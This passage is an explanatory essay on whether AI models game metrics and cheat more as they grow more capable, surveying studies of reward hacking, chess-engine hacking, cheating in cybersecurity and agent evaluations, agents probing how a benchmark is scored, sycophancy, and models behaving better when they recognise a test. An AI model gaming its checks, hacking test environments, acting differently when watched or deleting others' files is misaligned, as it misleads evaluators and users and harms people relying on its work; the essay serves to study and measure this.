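The newer chatbot's mistakes are more than twice as likely as the older one's to win users' approval, but it makes only a quarter as many on the same questions, so it misleads users less often. If users ask harder questions because it is more competent, it can mislead them more often than the older one did.

A model that can game a metric may not do so. Accountants know more ways to falsify a company's books than most people do, but few try. Developers can train a model towards gaming or away from it, so two equally capable models may behave differently.

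### Gaming rates by model and release date

In an early experiment on this question, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control and pandemic policy. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true goal. In some tasks this shift happened suddenly as capability increased. When the reward was the average speed of traffic near a motorway junction, larger networks learned to keep cars waiting on the ramp so that cars already on the motorway could drive fast.

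A sudden change is worrying because tests of weaker systems may give no warning of it. Gao and colleagues could predict the later part of their curves from the earlier part, but a developer can't rely on such predictions if behaviour changes abruptly at some level of capability. However, Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from the flawed reward, while language models also get training meant to make them honest, which could counteract the effect of a flawed reward.

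A 2025 chess experiment by Palisade Research also seemed to show gaming rising with capability. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how the researchers told models to win against a chess engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to hack the game in 36% of its 123 runs. Its later model o3 hacked it in 88% and never won fairly. But the experiment gave the models no honest way to win, so it reveals little about how they behave when they have one.

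Later comparisons found no steady rise in gaming. Gabor and colleagues tested ten models on their programming problems, from a 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no significant trend in gaming by release date, and the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved. Gaming may have moved to harder tasks, as in the last row of the table above.

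The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in July 2026 in tests that require a model to hack into a simulated system without breaking certain rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in some runs, but cheating rates didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

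AISI infers that training methods, including training for good behaviour, have a large effect on how often models cheat. That is plausible, but its figures include only cheating that an automated monitor detected. The detected rate could stay flat while undetected cheating rose. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often.

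Undetected cheating also makes a test a poor measure of skill. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Their pass rates therefore reflected their willingness to cheat as well as their skill. The strictest warning against cheating cut the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it made four of them cheat more.

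The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the figures.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
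| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Capability alone can't explain this range. If stronger models always cheated more, GPT-6.2 Astra would be near the bottom of the table instead of the top. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line, so that comparison isn't direct. The order of models with similar scores means little because the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5).

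Gray Swan keeps its test items private and, according to Faisal, pays for its public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

These are agent tasks, not epistemic tools. In one of them, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. A model that never does this might still flatter its users. Gray Swan also tests sycophancy. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that test, close to its 18.6% for cheating, but one model's results can't show whether the two tendencies go together.

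A model's cheating rate also varies with its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled unsuccessful.

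The effect also carried over to a new problem, where the agents had no teammates' work to look at. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A tool that behaves well when evaluators test it alone may therefore behave worse among other AI systems. AI writers on X could face this problem, because X publishes notes along with their ratings, and a writer could see that raters liked a rival's misleading note and learn from it. But Vaid's experiments involved tasks with automated checks, so they don't show that this happens on X.

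### When a system studies its test

In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal answer keys. Many had tasks that a mistake in the benchmark made impossible.

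Evaluators can make an answer key useless by replacing the questions, but knowing how a scorer works could still help a system with every task the scorer marks. Keeping the scoring method secret makes it harder to exploit, but also leaves more for a system to gain by discovering it. METR studied a single evaluation, and the agents included an unusually persistent internal model, so chatbots in general may try much less to discover how people score them.

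A system that realizes it is being tested can also change its behaviour, even if it doesn't know how it is scored. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. A held-out audit assumes that a chatbot behaves the same way in the audit as with ordinary users. As models improve, this assumption is likely to fail before the statistical ones do.

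In the earlier example, 10% of a company's chatbots were good. 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones passed the audit, so a chatbot that passed had a 50% chance of being good. Now suppose that half of the bad chatbots recognise the audit and behave well enough to pass. Out of 1,000 chatbots, 90 good ones still pass, but so do 495 bad ones, and the chance that a chatbot that passes is good falls to about 15%. The pass rate rises from 18% to 58.5%, so the company might think that its chatbots are improving.

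There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In an environment where Fable 5.2 often took a forbidden shortcut, peralice added one line to the prompt telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than its predecessor without the line, and 46 points less often with it. An audit that both models recognised could therefore exaggerate an improvement that was partly real. The author calls these results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and few audits are so easy to recognise.

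Developers have only begun to measure how evaluation awareness affects a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's published tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of audits, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had influenced one of its decisions, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit results for it.

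Even expert evaluators can disagree about what caused an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on a safety test in which Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model tested. AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better, but disagree about whether the reason was better training or the models' awareness of the test.

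A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested mostly threatens tests of conduct, such as whether a chatbot flatters people. It is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that knows it is in a forecasting test still doesn't know what will happen. An audit of users' beliefs can avoid recognition if evaluators survey a sample of ordinary users, with their consent, after their conversations have ended, because those conversations then contain no sign of a test. Paid participants working through a script would be easier to spot.

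### Which assumption fails first in the other remedies

A portfolio of metrics relies on answers that game one metric not gaming the rest. Better search makes this less likely to hold, because a model can look for answers that game every metric at once. If the metrics are all scores from AI judges, more capable judges also make it less likely, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlap more as their capabilities increase. Metrics based on different evidence should last longer. A more persuasive answer may get higher ratings for both honesty and clarity, but its persuasiveness doesn't change whether a cited page supports its claims.

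Rotating tests relies on it being harder to prepare for every likely test than to become good at the task itself. New questions will continue to expose memorized answers, but changing the test method is less likely to keep working. A model that recognises which kind of test it is taking can give the answers that kind rewards, without its developer preparing it for each kind separately. Drawing test cases from real conversations should work for longer, because the model still has to handle what people actually ask.

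The financial arrangements for independent graders should hold up best, because random assignment and pooled payment protect a grader from the developer's influence however capable the chatbot is. The grader's ability to recognise a good answer is likely to fail first. Sources and debate can delay this, but mostly on questions that a text can settle.

Lack of time may limit graders even sooner than lack of knowledge. AISI checks transcripts by hand to make sure cheating hasn't inflated its published results. It worries that pressure to keep pace with faster development will leave outside evaluators too little time for this work. If a company releases a new model every month, a grader who needs three months to test what users believe could fall behind, even with an excellent method.

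Scores tied to outcomes depend less on anyone's judgment. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty no matter how capable the forecaster is, as long as the forecaster can't affect the event. Capability weakens this condition only indirectly, because better forecasts attract more users, and a forecast that millions of people act on is more likely to change what it predicts.

### Warnings and grounds for hope

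In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, argues that machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. One of his examples is the difference between persuading people and helping them figure out what is true. He warns that people could gradually lose their ability to steer society as a result. The measurement problem matters even without that outcome, because a chatbot that games its ratings leaves its users worse informed.

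AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts to map ways people could lose the ability to audit and monitor AI systems as the systems improve.

Li and colleagues are more hopeful about Community Notes, even though they predicted helpfulness hacking there. They expect AI to improve rating as well as writing, by helping raters check claims and making them less likely to approve a note just because it reads well. They also think competition between human and AI writers will improve the notes. This would work only if raters' tools kept up with the writers, which is easier to arrange on a platform that publishes its data than in a company's private training process.

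AISI's position on cheating is somewhere in between. It would prefer developers to train models not to cheat, but notes that researchers reported cheating in leading models more than a year earlier and that removing it reliably may not be easy. Gray Swan's lowest scores suggest that developers can reduce obvious cheating to about one run in a hundred. The scores are weaker evidence about subtle gaming, because a model can stop the cheating that graders recognise and still mislead them without their noticing.

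Developers could test the two views directly for an epistemic metric. Each time they release a model, experts could check a random sample of the answers that users approved, without knowing which model wrote them. If the share of wrong answers stays low as users ask harder questions, the metric remains reliable. If that share rises while approval also rises, the metric is becoming less reliable, regardless of how often models cheat on agent tasks.
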